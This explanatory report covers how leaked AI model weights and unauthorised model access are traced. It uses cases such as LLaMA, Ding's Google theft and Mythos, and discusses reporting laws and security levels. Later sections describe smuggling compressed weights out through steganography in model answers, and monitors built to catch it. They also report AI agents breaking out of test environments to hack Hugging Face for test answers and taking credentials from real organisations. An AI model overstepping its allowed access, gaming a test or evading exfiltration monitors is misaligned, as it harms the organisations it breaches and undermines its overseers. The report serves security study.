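The uploader of a torrent is exposed during the first few hours. Participants' programs exchange lists of the pieces they hold, and at the start only the uploader's program has them all. Nobody else can finish until the uploader has sent out every piece at least once. Sending LLaMA's 235 gigabytes once takes just over five hours at 100 megabits per second, so this period could have ended as early as 1:30 p.m. in California on the day of the post. Somebody who connected during that time and recorded the lists could probably have picked out llamanon's internet address. Once several people had complete copies, the lists would no longer have distinguished the uploader.

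An internet provider can match an IP address and a time to a subscriber if it still has the records, but the subscriber is the person who pays the bill, and someone else may have used the connection. In Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales (2018), a US appeals court ruled that a film company could not sue a man for piracy just because the internet connection was in his name. He ran an adult care home, where residents and visitors could use the connection.

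### Linwei Ding's copies of Google's documents

Nobody appears to have brought a public criminal case over the leaked weights of a leading model. The closest case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, because Google and the FBI traced stolen AI files to one employee and a jury heard the evidence. Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres and needed access to confidential files to do his job.

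He took more than 2,000 pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied material from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Google's software monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors said this method helped Ding avoid immediate detection. Presumably the new PDFs lacked the original files' identifying metadata, much as a weight file loses the serial number in its header when someone rewrites it.

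| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding makes his first upload |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last upload in this series |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, to a second account, while in China |
| 8 December 2023 | After Google detects the new uploads, he signs a statement that he has deleted all his copies |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google finds the 2022–23 uploads |
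| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home |
| 5 March 2024 | A grand jury charges him with four counts of theft |
| 4 February 2025 | A grand jury expands the charges to 14 counts |
| 29 January 2026 | A trial jury convicts him on all 14 |

Google noticed the December uploads within six days. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google does not seem to have looked for them then, although it had the records.

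On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese startup. This led it to suspend his access, lock his laptop remotely and search his network history, where it found nearly a year of uploads. By then Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

Ding's badge had opened an office door in California on 4, 6 and 8 December, while he was in China. Google's camera footage showed another employee scanning the badge, and that employee told Google that Ding had asked for this. Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identified the helper as one of his former interns.

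Google's security system raises an alert when an employee's account connects from one place while their badge opens a door in another. The borrowed badge could therefore have exposed Ding if he had logged in from China on a day it was used. Prosecutors did not mention any such alert in the indictment.

Both personal accounts were with Google, but the FBI still got a search warrant for their contents. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), prosecutors counted more than 500 confidential files in the first account. A year later they counted more than 1,000, presumably because investigators had reviewed more of the material.

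Linking the files to Ding was unusually easy because he used his own work laptop and his own account, and admitted to the December uploads. Somebody who posted weights anonymously would not leave such direct evidence.

Other companies have also checked their logs late. In a criminal case over Apple's self-driving car project, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that an engineer accepted a job elsewhere more than four months before resigning. Apple reviewed its access logs in about May 2018, after the engineer's last day in April.

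### The group that used Mythos

Investigators had better records when outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, because the computers running the model could log each request. But the public does not know who the users were.

The group gained access on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model. Its members belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service. Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model*, described the group as known for seeking information about unreleased models.

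The group got in with the login details of the member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that they guessed the model's web address with the help of data that hackers had taken from another supplier, Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public on 21 April. Its source asked not to be named for fear of reprisal, and backed up the account with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had used the model regularly for two weeks, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

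Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. This wording suggests that the company learned of the problem from the journalists, but it may have known earlier without disclosing it. Doyle wrote that the group had made many attempts before it succeeded. If those attempts reached Anthropic's or the vendor's servers, the logs may have contained warning signs that nobody acted on.

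Anthropic said it had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor. In late April, VKTR reported that the company had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off the group's access. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings since. Nobody had publicly named any of the users by 23 April, and no arrest or lawsuit appears to have followed.

Anthropic may know more than it has made public. The contractor could have looked up the login's owner in minutes, but that would not show whether the owner had lent it to the others or one of them had taken it. If the whole group used the same login, the logs would show one account, and only the IP addresses might tell the users apart. To learn more, Anthropic would have to question the account's owner or go to court to get the members' details from Discord.

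### Cutting off a customer and convicting a person

To stop supplying a customer, a developer needs to identify only the customer. Its contract may let it end the arrangement on suspicion, or make the customer liable for any leaked copy, whoever took it. If the customer sues, the court will decide which side's account is more likely to be true. In a criminal trial, prosecutors must convince every juror, beyond reasonable doubt, that a particular person committed the offence.

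An example shows how far apart these standards are. Suppose that one of 300 people at a customer leaked the weights, and that the leaker made a large transfer shortly beforehand. The evidence against one employee then builds up as follows:

- The employee made a large transfer in that period, as did 2% of the innocent staff, or about six people. The chance that this employee is the leaker is about one in seven.
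- The employee was also in the building during the transfer that took the weights, as were 10% of the innocent staff. The chance rises to about 63%.
- The employee's laptop also held the leaked version before the upload, which would be true of 1% of the innocent staff. The chance is now above 99%.

The developer could reasonably cut off the customer before taking any of these steps, since it already knows the leak came from that customer. After the second step, it might win a lawsuit against the employee, but a 37% chance of innocence is far too high for a criminal conviction.

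The calculation assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent. That assumption fails if a thief used a colleague's password, badge and laptop, because all three would implicate the colleague. Ding's case shows how easily one person can use another's badge.

Cutting off a customer does not get the weights back. A developer can demand a signed statement that the customer has deleted its copy, but such a statement may be worthless. Ding signed his statement on 8 December 2023. According to the evidence at trial, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, and so after signing.

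A criminal conviction also requires proof of more than copying. On the theft charges, prosecutors had to show that Ding took trade secrets, meant to benefit someone other than Google and knew this would harm Google. His lawyers argued that many of the documents were not legally secret, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open them and Google's confidentiality labels were inconsistent. They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The jury convicted him after three hours.

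To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors also had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, as Courthouse News reported. He threw out the espionage counts in August 2026 because he decided that no rational jury could have found such intent or knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his view that Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

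On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). The maximum sentence was ten years for each theft count. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000. MLex reported that the State Department later imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, which did not require a criminal conviction.

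A weight leak could be harder to prosecute than Ding's theft, even with the right person in court. If a developer had given the weights to many outsiders, defence lawyers could argue that it had not kept them secret. In Mistral's case, they could cite Mensch's remark that the company had distributed its model "quite openly". Purpose could also be difficult to prove. Even if Mistral's customer had found the "over-enthusiastic employee" and obtained a full confession, prosecutors under American law would still have had to show that somebody who gave the weights away for nothing meant to benefit others economically and knew the leak would harm Mistral.

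## How long it took in each known case

The length of a trace depends on where the clock starts and stops. From the day the weights got out, it can run to any of five later points:

- discovery, when the developer learns that outsiders have the weights
- confirmation, when the developer publicly admits that the file is its own
- the copy, when the developer knows whose copy leaked
- the person, when it knows who let that copy out
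- public naming, when outsiders learn who that person is

Most of the known dates show only that something had happened by then. Mensch's post of 31 January 2024 shows that Mistral had found the customer by that day, but the company may have known for days. The employee could also have copied the file long before anyone posted it, since Mistral had finished the main training four months before miqu appeared on Hugging Face. When the copying date is unknown, the delay has to be measured from the file's first public appearance, which makes it look shorter than it was.

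### Image models in 2022 and 2023

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked seven months before LLaMA. Its developers first gave the weights to approved researchers, who downloaded them from Hugging Face, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The research licence forbade recipients to pass the weights on without the authors' consent. Rombach and Esser replaced that licence at the public release (*Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, 2022).

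Stable Diffusion's weights still reached 4chan before the public release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* describes 4chan users making fake pornographic images of celebrities with the leaked model, and dates this to 17 August 2022. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, dates the public release to 22 August, so the model leaked at least five days early if the database's date is right. ActuIA, a French AI magazine, also reported that the model leaked before its release. The leak most likely came through one of the approved researchers, but nobody appears to have identified a source.

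The NovelAI leak of October 2022 began with a break-in, and the intruder's name is not public. NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and making pictures with AI. In a takedown notice to GitHub, its owner, Anlatan, confirmed that people were circulating its model and development code. Anlatan complained that one user's projects linked to the leaked files and contained part of its internal software, and that it had caught the same user distributing its model once before. This user was easy to find because the projects were public, but someone who reposts stolen files isn't necessarily the thief. Per-copy marks would not have helped identify the intruder, who took the company's own copy.

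In 2023 Stability AI offered SDXL 0.9, a newer image model, for research only. Applicants had to log in with an academic email address, and the company planned an open release for mid-July. By 9 July the model was on torrent sites, according to a dated log by Civitai (2023), a site for sharing image models. Testers and other creators already had early copies, so the leak could have come from them or from an approved academic.

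Stability's response was inconsistent. Hugging Face removed copies of the leaked files at Stability's request. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face staff member, multimodalart, told one user that their collection of models would be made private until they deleted the SDXL files, and the user deleted them. But on 9 July Stability let everyone download the model from its own page. Two days later Civitai noted that people had to apply again, though Stability was accepting every application. No account of the leak names its source.

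### Two doubtful leaks before a release

There is too little evidence to say how long two later cases took. The GenAI360 newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported, without confirmation from Meta, that the company's largest Llama model had "allegedly" appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan in July 2024, one day before its official release.

The other case involves gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025 as its first open language model in years (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). A post on X had drawn attention to a 120-billion-weight OpenAI model on Hugging Face a little over four days earlier, at 08:42 UTC on 1 August according to the post's ID. Commenters on the forum Hacker News, where skadamat shared the post as *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*, argued over whether OpenAI had uploaded the model by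 accident or on purpose.

OpenAI alluded to the episode when it released the model. A sample prompt in *Introducing gpt-oss* mentions that "some details about you have leaked onto the internet in the last couple days". Details about a model's design are not weights, and there is no good evidence that an outsider obtained a complete copy of the weights. If the commenters were right that OpenAI made the upload, tracing the source would have involved little more than finding the employee responsible.

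### Fireworks AI in October 2026

The closest case to a confirmed weight leak in 2026 is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Someone used the company's internal login details to get into customers' accounts. Fireworks discovered the breach on 6 October, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

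Fireworks announced on 9 November, 34 days later, that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The incomplete models were presumably customers' own, saved partway through training. Fireworks did not say that the intruders had copied them, so this may not be a weight leak. The company linked the breach to a well-known criminal group that works for money, but the published reports do not name the group or any member.

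On 24 October an intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. Notion, a customer that makes workplace software, told its users that it had heard about an incident at Fireworks on 2 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned Notion that intruders might have reached customer data. Likewise, a developer that keeps weights with another company cannot start a trace until that company tells it about the breach.

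The alleged Anthropic checkpoint "numbat" would be a much larger leak than any of these if genuine. burner22 refused to say how they got it and asked people not to send messages about the source. Nobody has shown that the file came from Anthropic, so no tracing time can be given.

### The known times

The times below run from the first known copying or appearance, unless the table gives another starting point. The last two cases did not involve weights, but they are the best-documented comparisons.

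| Case | Discovery | Confirmation | Copy or account | Person | Public naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | None |
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Unclear | Yes, date unclear | Anlatan's own copy | Not public | None |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | At most 4 days | Never outright | Not public | Not public | None |
| SDXL 0.9, summer 2023 | Not public | Only through takedown requests | Not public | Not public | None |
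| Mistral's miqu, January 2024 | At most 3 to 6 days | 3 to 6 days | At most 3 to 6 days | At most 3 to 6 days | None |
| Fireworks AI, early October 2026 (copying of weights not confirmed) | Not public | Breach within days of discovery, effect on models after 34 | Internal login details, date not public | A criminal group within 34 days of discovery, no individual | None |
| Ding's copies of Google documents, from May 2022 | 19 months | 21 months, through the criminal charges | 19 months | 19 months | 21 months |
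| Unauthorised use of Mythos, April 2026 | At most 14 days | 14 days | Not public | Not public | None |

"Not public" means that nobody outside the developer can tell whether it traced the source, as with most of the weight leaks.

### What made a trace fast or slow

Mistral's is the only weight leak publicly reported to have been traced to a recipient, so any lesson about speed relies on one case and on Mensch's account of it. It probably helped that Mistral had given the model to only a few customers and could examine the publicly posted file. A developer can learn of a leak from a public file and find evidence of its source in it, such as a per-copy mark or a forgotten script.

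Carelessness can make tracing even faster. The download link in the LLaMA torrent and Ding's use of his own cloud account both pointed almost directly to one person or a short list of possible sources.

Google had logs of Ding's first uploads throughout the 19-month delay, but almost all of that time passed before it started searching them.

Developers also have less reason to search for a leaker once they have released the model themselves. Stability opened Stable Diffusion to the public within days of the leak and SDXL 0.9 within weeks of offering it to researchers. By finding the leaker, the company would have learned whom not to trust with its next model, but it would not have protected anything still secret. Stability may never have tried, so the lack of a named source in these cases is weak evidence that tracing is hard.

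A trace should also take longer when there are many identical copies, but this can't be tested directly on the known cases because no developer has published both how many recipients it had and how long its search took.

### Copying is much faster than tracing

The smallest miqu file, at 25.5 gigabytes, takes about 34 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Mistral confirmed the leak about three days after the upload, which was long enough for one person to download the file more than 120 times, and many people were downloading it at once.

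Torrents can spread a file even faster, because each person who finishes downloading it can pass it on. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* reports that llamanon's torrent held only the 7-billion and 65-billion versions. At 16 bits per weight, these take up about 144 gigabytes, which takes about 3.2 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. If everyone with a full copy sent one to a new person at that speed, the number of copies would double every 3.2 hours. It could have doubled 20 times in the 64 hours before the Meta link stopped working, giving about a million copies, though the real number must have been far smaller because most people had slower connections or no interest in the file. Even five doublings, or 32 copies in 16 hours, would have made the weights impossible to recall.

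A fast trace is still useful while a leak continues. Ding's first series of uploads lasted more than 11 months, so discovery in the first week would have prevented most of the loss. A fast trace also helps when someone has unauthorised access to a running model. Greig reports that criminals used stolen logins to run AI models at other companies' expense, and that charges at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off access.

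Records also disappear with time. If a company deletes camera footage after 30 days, an investigation that starts on day 34 cannot use it. A developer that hopes to identify the leaker should therefore save its logs and footage as soon as it learns of a leak, before it knows whether it will need them.

### Leaks missing from the record

The known cases probably make developers seem quicker to discover leaks than they are. The LLaMA, miqu and image model leaks became known because somebody posted the files on public sites, where strangers noticed them. If a thief kept the weights or sold them privately, the leak might not be discovered for years, if ever, and it would be missing from the table.

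Recent years are especially misleading because their slow discoveries have not happened yet. Suppose two leaks happened at the end of every month from January 2023, one discovered after a month and the other after three years. By the end of 2026, people would know about 47 of the 48 quick ones and 12 of the 48 slow ones. The slow ones would make up half of all leaks but only a fifth of known cases. The average delay among known leaks would be about eight months, compared with a true average of 18.5. The gap is wider if some leaks never come to light.

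The record is skewed in the opposite direction for identifying leakers, because a company that finds one may settle the matter privately to avoid embarrassing a customer or admitting poor security. Outsiders cannot tell these successful traces from failures. Mistral's case may be known partly because the story did the company little harm.

The rate of weight leaks is unknown for the same reason, so the number of rows does not show how often they happen. RAND's 2024 count also covered only leaks that had become public.

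### Reporting deadlines

New laws could fill some of the gaps by requiring developers to report stolen weights to the authorities. Two American states have passed such laws, and the EU has a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI. They differ most in whether a theft must have hurt someone before developers are expected to report it.

| Rule | Leaks covered | Must harm have followed? | First report due |
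|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of the weights of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, after amendments | Apparently yes | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | No | 5 days after the developer becomes aware |

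SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. LLaMA took less than a hundredth of that, so the law would not have covered its leak. Even if a model exceeded the threshold, a developer that found its weights on a torrent site would not have to report the theft unless someone had died or been injured as a result. That link could be hard to prove, because a stolen model may do harm on a stranger's computer without anyone connecting the harm to the theft.

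New York's legislature first passed a broader version in June 2025. It covered the theft or accidental release of weights when there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred yet. Amendments in 2026 largely adopted California's definitions, so the law should no longer cover theft alone. New York's deadline is three days, compared with 15 in California.

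The EU code treats the theft itself as an incident. It applies only to developers that sign it, and only to their most capable models, which the EU classes as posing systemic risk. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in July 2025. Signatories must follow an initial report with updates at least every four weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must describe the chain of events and, eventually, its root cause. Of the three rules, this one comes closest to requiring a trace, but a developer could describe how the weights left its servers without knowing who took them.

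These reports may not make the public record more complete, because California keeps them confidential and requires its emergency services office to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

All three reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident or concludes that one has happened. If Ding had taken weights instead of documents, Google could have gone 19 months without reporting the theft and without missing a deadline. None of the rules sets a deadline for finding the source, so a developer that reports a theft promptly complies even if it never identifies the leaker.

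## What a stronger leak would look like

Whoever posted LLaMA and miqu helped investigators by putting the files where anyone could examine them. A future leak could do more damage or be harder to trace in four ways, each of which can happen without the others:

- The model could be more capable. It would do more harm in the wrong hands and attract better-equipped thieves, but investigators could identify the file by the same tests.
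- The thief could be more skilled and work through other people's accounts and machines, which mostly hides the person.
- The thief could keep the file secret, which leaves investigators nothing to test.
- The thief could alter the weights, which damages the marks that identify a copy and may even hide which model they came from.

A state intelligence service might do all of this at once.

| Leak | Which model? | Whose copy? | Which person? |
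|---|---|---|---|
| More capable model, file posted | Yes | Yes, if the developer marked the copies | Depends on logs and witnesses |
| Skilled thief, file posted | Yes | Yes, if the thief failed to remove the mark | Often no further than an account |
| File kept secret | Only from signs of the theft | Only from signs of the theft | Only from logs or a witness |
| Weights retrained, file posted | Usually | Only if a mark survives | Depends on logs and witnesses |
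| Weights used to teach another model | Seldom with confidence | Almost never | Only from logs or a witness |

### Weights that never appear in public

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that an advanced intruder could take weights and misuse them without anyone knowing. If the thief keeps the copy private, the developer cannot run a lineage test on it or check it for a per-copy mark. The developer can then discover and trace the theft only from other evidence, such as an unusual transfer in the logs, a colleague's suspicion or a tip from an intelligence service.

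That situation may be common among the most skilled thieves. RAND wrote in 2024 that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A government may therefore know of a theft without the public ever learning of it.

The developer has little time to notice a fast copy. At 220 megabytes per second, the top speed Presser reported for Meta's LLaMA link, a 130-gigabyte model takes about 10 minutes to copy and a one-terabyte model about 76. If an engineer cuts the connection 15 minutes into the copy, the thief already has all of the smaller model but only a fifth of the larger one, which is worth far less than the complete model.

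A developer can lengthen this window by limiting how fast its servers can send data out. At 10 megabits per second, the one-terabyte copy would take more than nine days. An insider with physical access could avoid the limit by carrying the weights out on a drive.

### Shrinking the weights and smuggling them out

A model's large file size protects it less if a thief can compress the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) replaced each small group of weights with the closest match from a short list of patterns. They stored only the list and the number of the matching pattern for each group, then compressed the remaining errors the same way. The compressed model is too damaged to use immediately, but a thief can decompress the weights later and repair them by fine-tuning.

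They used this to compress a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its size at 16 bits. After repair on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the original training text, the model scored 54.9% on the MMLU exam, down from 56.5% before compression.

A model with 7 billion weights did worse. At 1.52 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though the team had used only 50 million tokens to repair it. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may shrink by 100 times or more. They base that estimate on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and did not run full evaluations of the large models they compressed that heavily.

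Compression matters most if the thief has to extract the weights slowly. Brown and colleagues imagine an intruder who controls a server running the model but can send data out only inside the model's ordinary answers to customers. The intruder hides bits of the weights in the choice of words, a technique called steganography, and collects the answers through fake accounts. The number of days this takes is the size of the compressed model divided by the hidden data the accounts receive per day.

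They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 terabytes), up to 200,000 fake accounts and one hidden bit in every ten. With ten pages of text per account per day, their figures give these times:

| What each account receives per day | Without compression | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

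If the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief using only text would escape notice for 6,000 days about once in 400 tries, and for 188 days 83% of the time. The 0.1% is an assumption that the team calls highly situational. The model also gives large and small thefts the same daily chance of being noticed, so it probably understates the risk of being caught during the fastest thefts.

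*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can look for this kind of theft by repeating customers' requests on a trusted server and comparing the answers. But answers from an honest server sometimes differ too, as the copies of miqu showed, and a thief who works slowly could hide the theft among these differences.

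*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) deals with this by combining weak evidence from many answers. In a simplified example, 1% of an honest server's answers differ from the trusted server's, and the developer wants to catch a compromised server where 2% differ. The developer starts with a score of 1, doubles it whenever an answer differs, and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 whenever an answer matches.

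- On an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.98/0.99 = 1. The score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the monitoring lasts.
- On the compromised server, the score grows by about 0.4% per answer and typically reaches 1,000 after some 1,800 answers.

The limit on false alarms holds only if honest answers on the busy servers differ as often as they did when the developer measured the 1%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested their method on four models. Their tests included a thief who changes a word only where two choices are almost equally likely, which makes the thief harder to catch but also reduces how much data gets out.

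An alarm would show the developer which server the thief controlled. The accounts that received the suspicious answers would be a second lead, since somebody has to collect the hidden data, but a careful thief would have opened them under false names. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers, so at least one leading developer is studying the problem.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 study sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it. Several of the measures would also help a developer notice or trace a theft.

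| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | A measure useful for tracing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A log of who opened sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Monitoring of every copy of the weights on the company's network |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automatic detection of unusual activity, and decoys that reveal an intruder |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Output limits built into the hardware, and logs that hardware protects from tampering |
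| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | One-way data connections, in a later RAND design |

The jump from level 2 to level 3 matters for defending against insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a level 2 system. Protected logs matter against state attackers, because an intruder with administrator access could otherwise delete the evidence. Google could reconstruct Ding's uploads because its records were intact.

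An early assessment, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most labs at level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research. These were one expert's estimates, and nobody outside the companies can check them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also had to estimate the labs' levels because nobody had stated them publicly. The speaker said some labs still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, which RAND's level 2 rules out.

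Most of the later work concerns level 5. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, called for a national programme to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo warned that AI would also make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for buildings that run trained models and protect them from the most capable states. The first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in May 2026. These plans and requirements do not show that any company has reached level 5.

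A state that could not get the weights might try to steal the methods for making them instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to do this, and noted that some of the know-how can pass to an outsider in a short conversation. A leak of that kind would leave even less to trace than a copy of the weights.

### Altered weights and copied abilities

A thief who has time can retrain stolen weights before using them. If the retrained model ever becomes public, investigators can probably still identify the original, as Zhu and colleagues did for the heavily retrained Llemma. Comparing weights can also work after extreme compression. Even if the total squared error were half the sum of the squared weights, the cosine similarity between the original and compressed weights would still be about 0.7, while unrelated models score near zero.

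The marks that identify a copy are more fragile, as the tests of planted behaviours showed. A thief who keeps the file private also has years to search for them.

Brown and colleagues tested a mark meant for thefts from the developer's own servers, where there is no outside recipient to identify. They hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model to record the exact time and the data centre or server the copy came from. Writing the message took a tenth of a second on one chip, so a developer could update it often. If the weights surfaced years later, the mark could narrow the search to one machine and a short period, though the developer would still need its logs from that time to identify a person.

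The researchers recovered the whole message after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, which is very light training. They did not test deliberate removal or report whether the mark survives the same paper's compression method, which a thief would most likely use.

Stolen weights are much harder to recognise if the thief uses them to train another model by distillation. Comparing the two models' weights shows no link, and marks hidden in the original weights do not carry over. A planted answer to a secret request would pass to the new model only if the thief happened to use that request in training. A general habit, such as the bias towards certain words in French that Gloaguen and colleagues describe, could pass on more easily because it affects every French answer. It would identify the original model but not which copy leaked, unless the developer had given each copy a different habit.

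Distillation does not require stolen weights. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain its models.

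Distillation leaves different evidence from a weight theft. A company that distils a model through its public service has to send requests, so the developer's records contain accounts, payments and the questions. The records are less useful if the company buys conversations from other people who used the model, a route that Martindale described as hard to stop. A thief with the weights can generate as many answers as they like on their own machines, and the developer has no record of them.

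Weight theft and distillation are also easy to confuse. If a new model answers much like an American one, the similarity does not show whether its maker had the weights or only collected the American model's answers. A thief who used stolen weights to train a new model could admit to distillation and hide the theft.

### When the intruder is software

In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, though no one had told them to attack that company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous system had moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to an open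 model on its own machines.

The reconstruction did not reveal who had launched the agents or which model drove them. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well the models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards turned off, when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

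In an August technical report, OpenAI described how the two investigations were connected. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data. Two days later an alert led its staff to suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems that seemed unrelated to the breach. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found both that account and the name of an OpenAI server.

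The match came nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. Until then, Hugging Face had not identified its attacker, and OpenAI knew its agents had misbehaved but had not identified a victim. OpenAI could have been quicker. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that staff on duty decided not to stop the test.

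The trace also relied on OpenAI keeping records and coming forward. A criminal running an open model on rented machines would do neither, and the victim might never get further than Hugging Face did on 16 July.

Neither company has reported that the agents took model weights. OpenAI listed credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts. According to Sabin, the agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, but she did not report any theft of weights there.

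OpenAI restricted the weights of the models involved. It reported that it had shut down the whole family by 23 July, but then found another checkpoint in it still in use and shut that down on 29 July. A developer that overlooks one of its own checkpoints for six days may also have trouble listing everyone who could have copied it.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic reported no theft of weights and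 said no model had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. Anthropic had the evidence in its own records and found all three incidents in a day once it looked, but the records of the earliest had gone unexamined for about three months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that a wider search raised the count to four, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic later agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigate for an initial eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff, which should give outsiders more than the company's own account.

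If an AI agent copied weights in the same way, the developer could probably work out which model did it and from which server. Investigators might not be able to name a person who leaked the weights, because nobody would have decided to take them. They could instead ask who gave the agent access and who ignored the alarms. Prosecutors would struggle to bring a theft charge like Ding's, which depends on intent.

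The authorities can still pursue OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in August, according to Sabin. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

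### Anthropic's delayed training run

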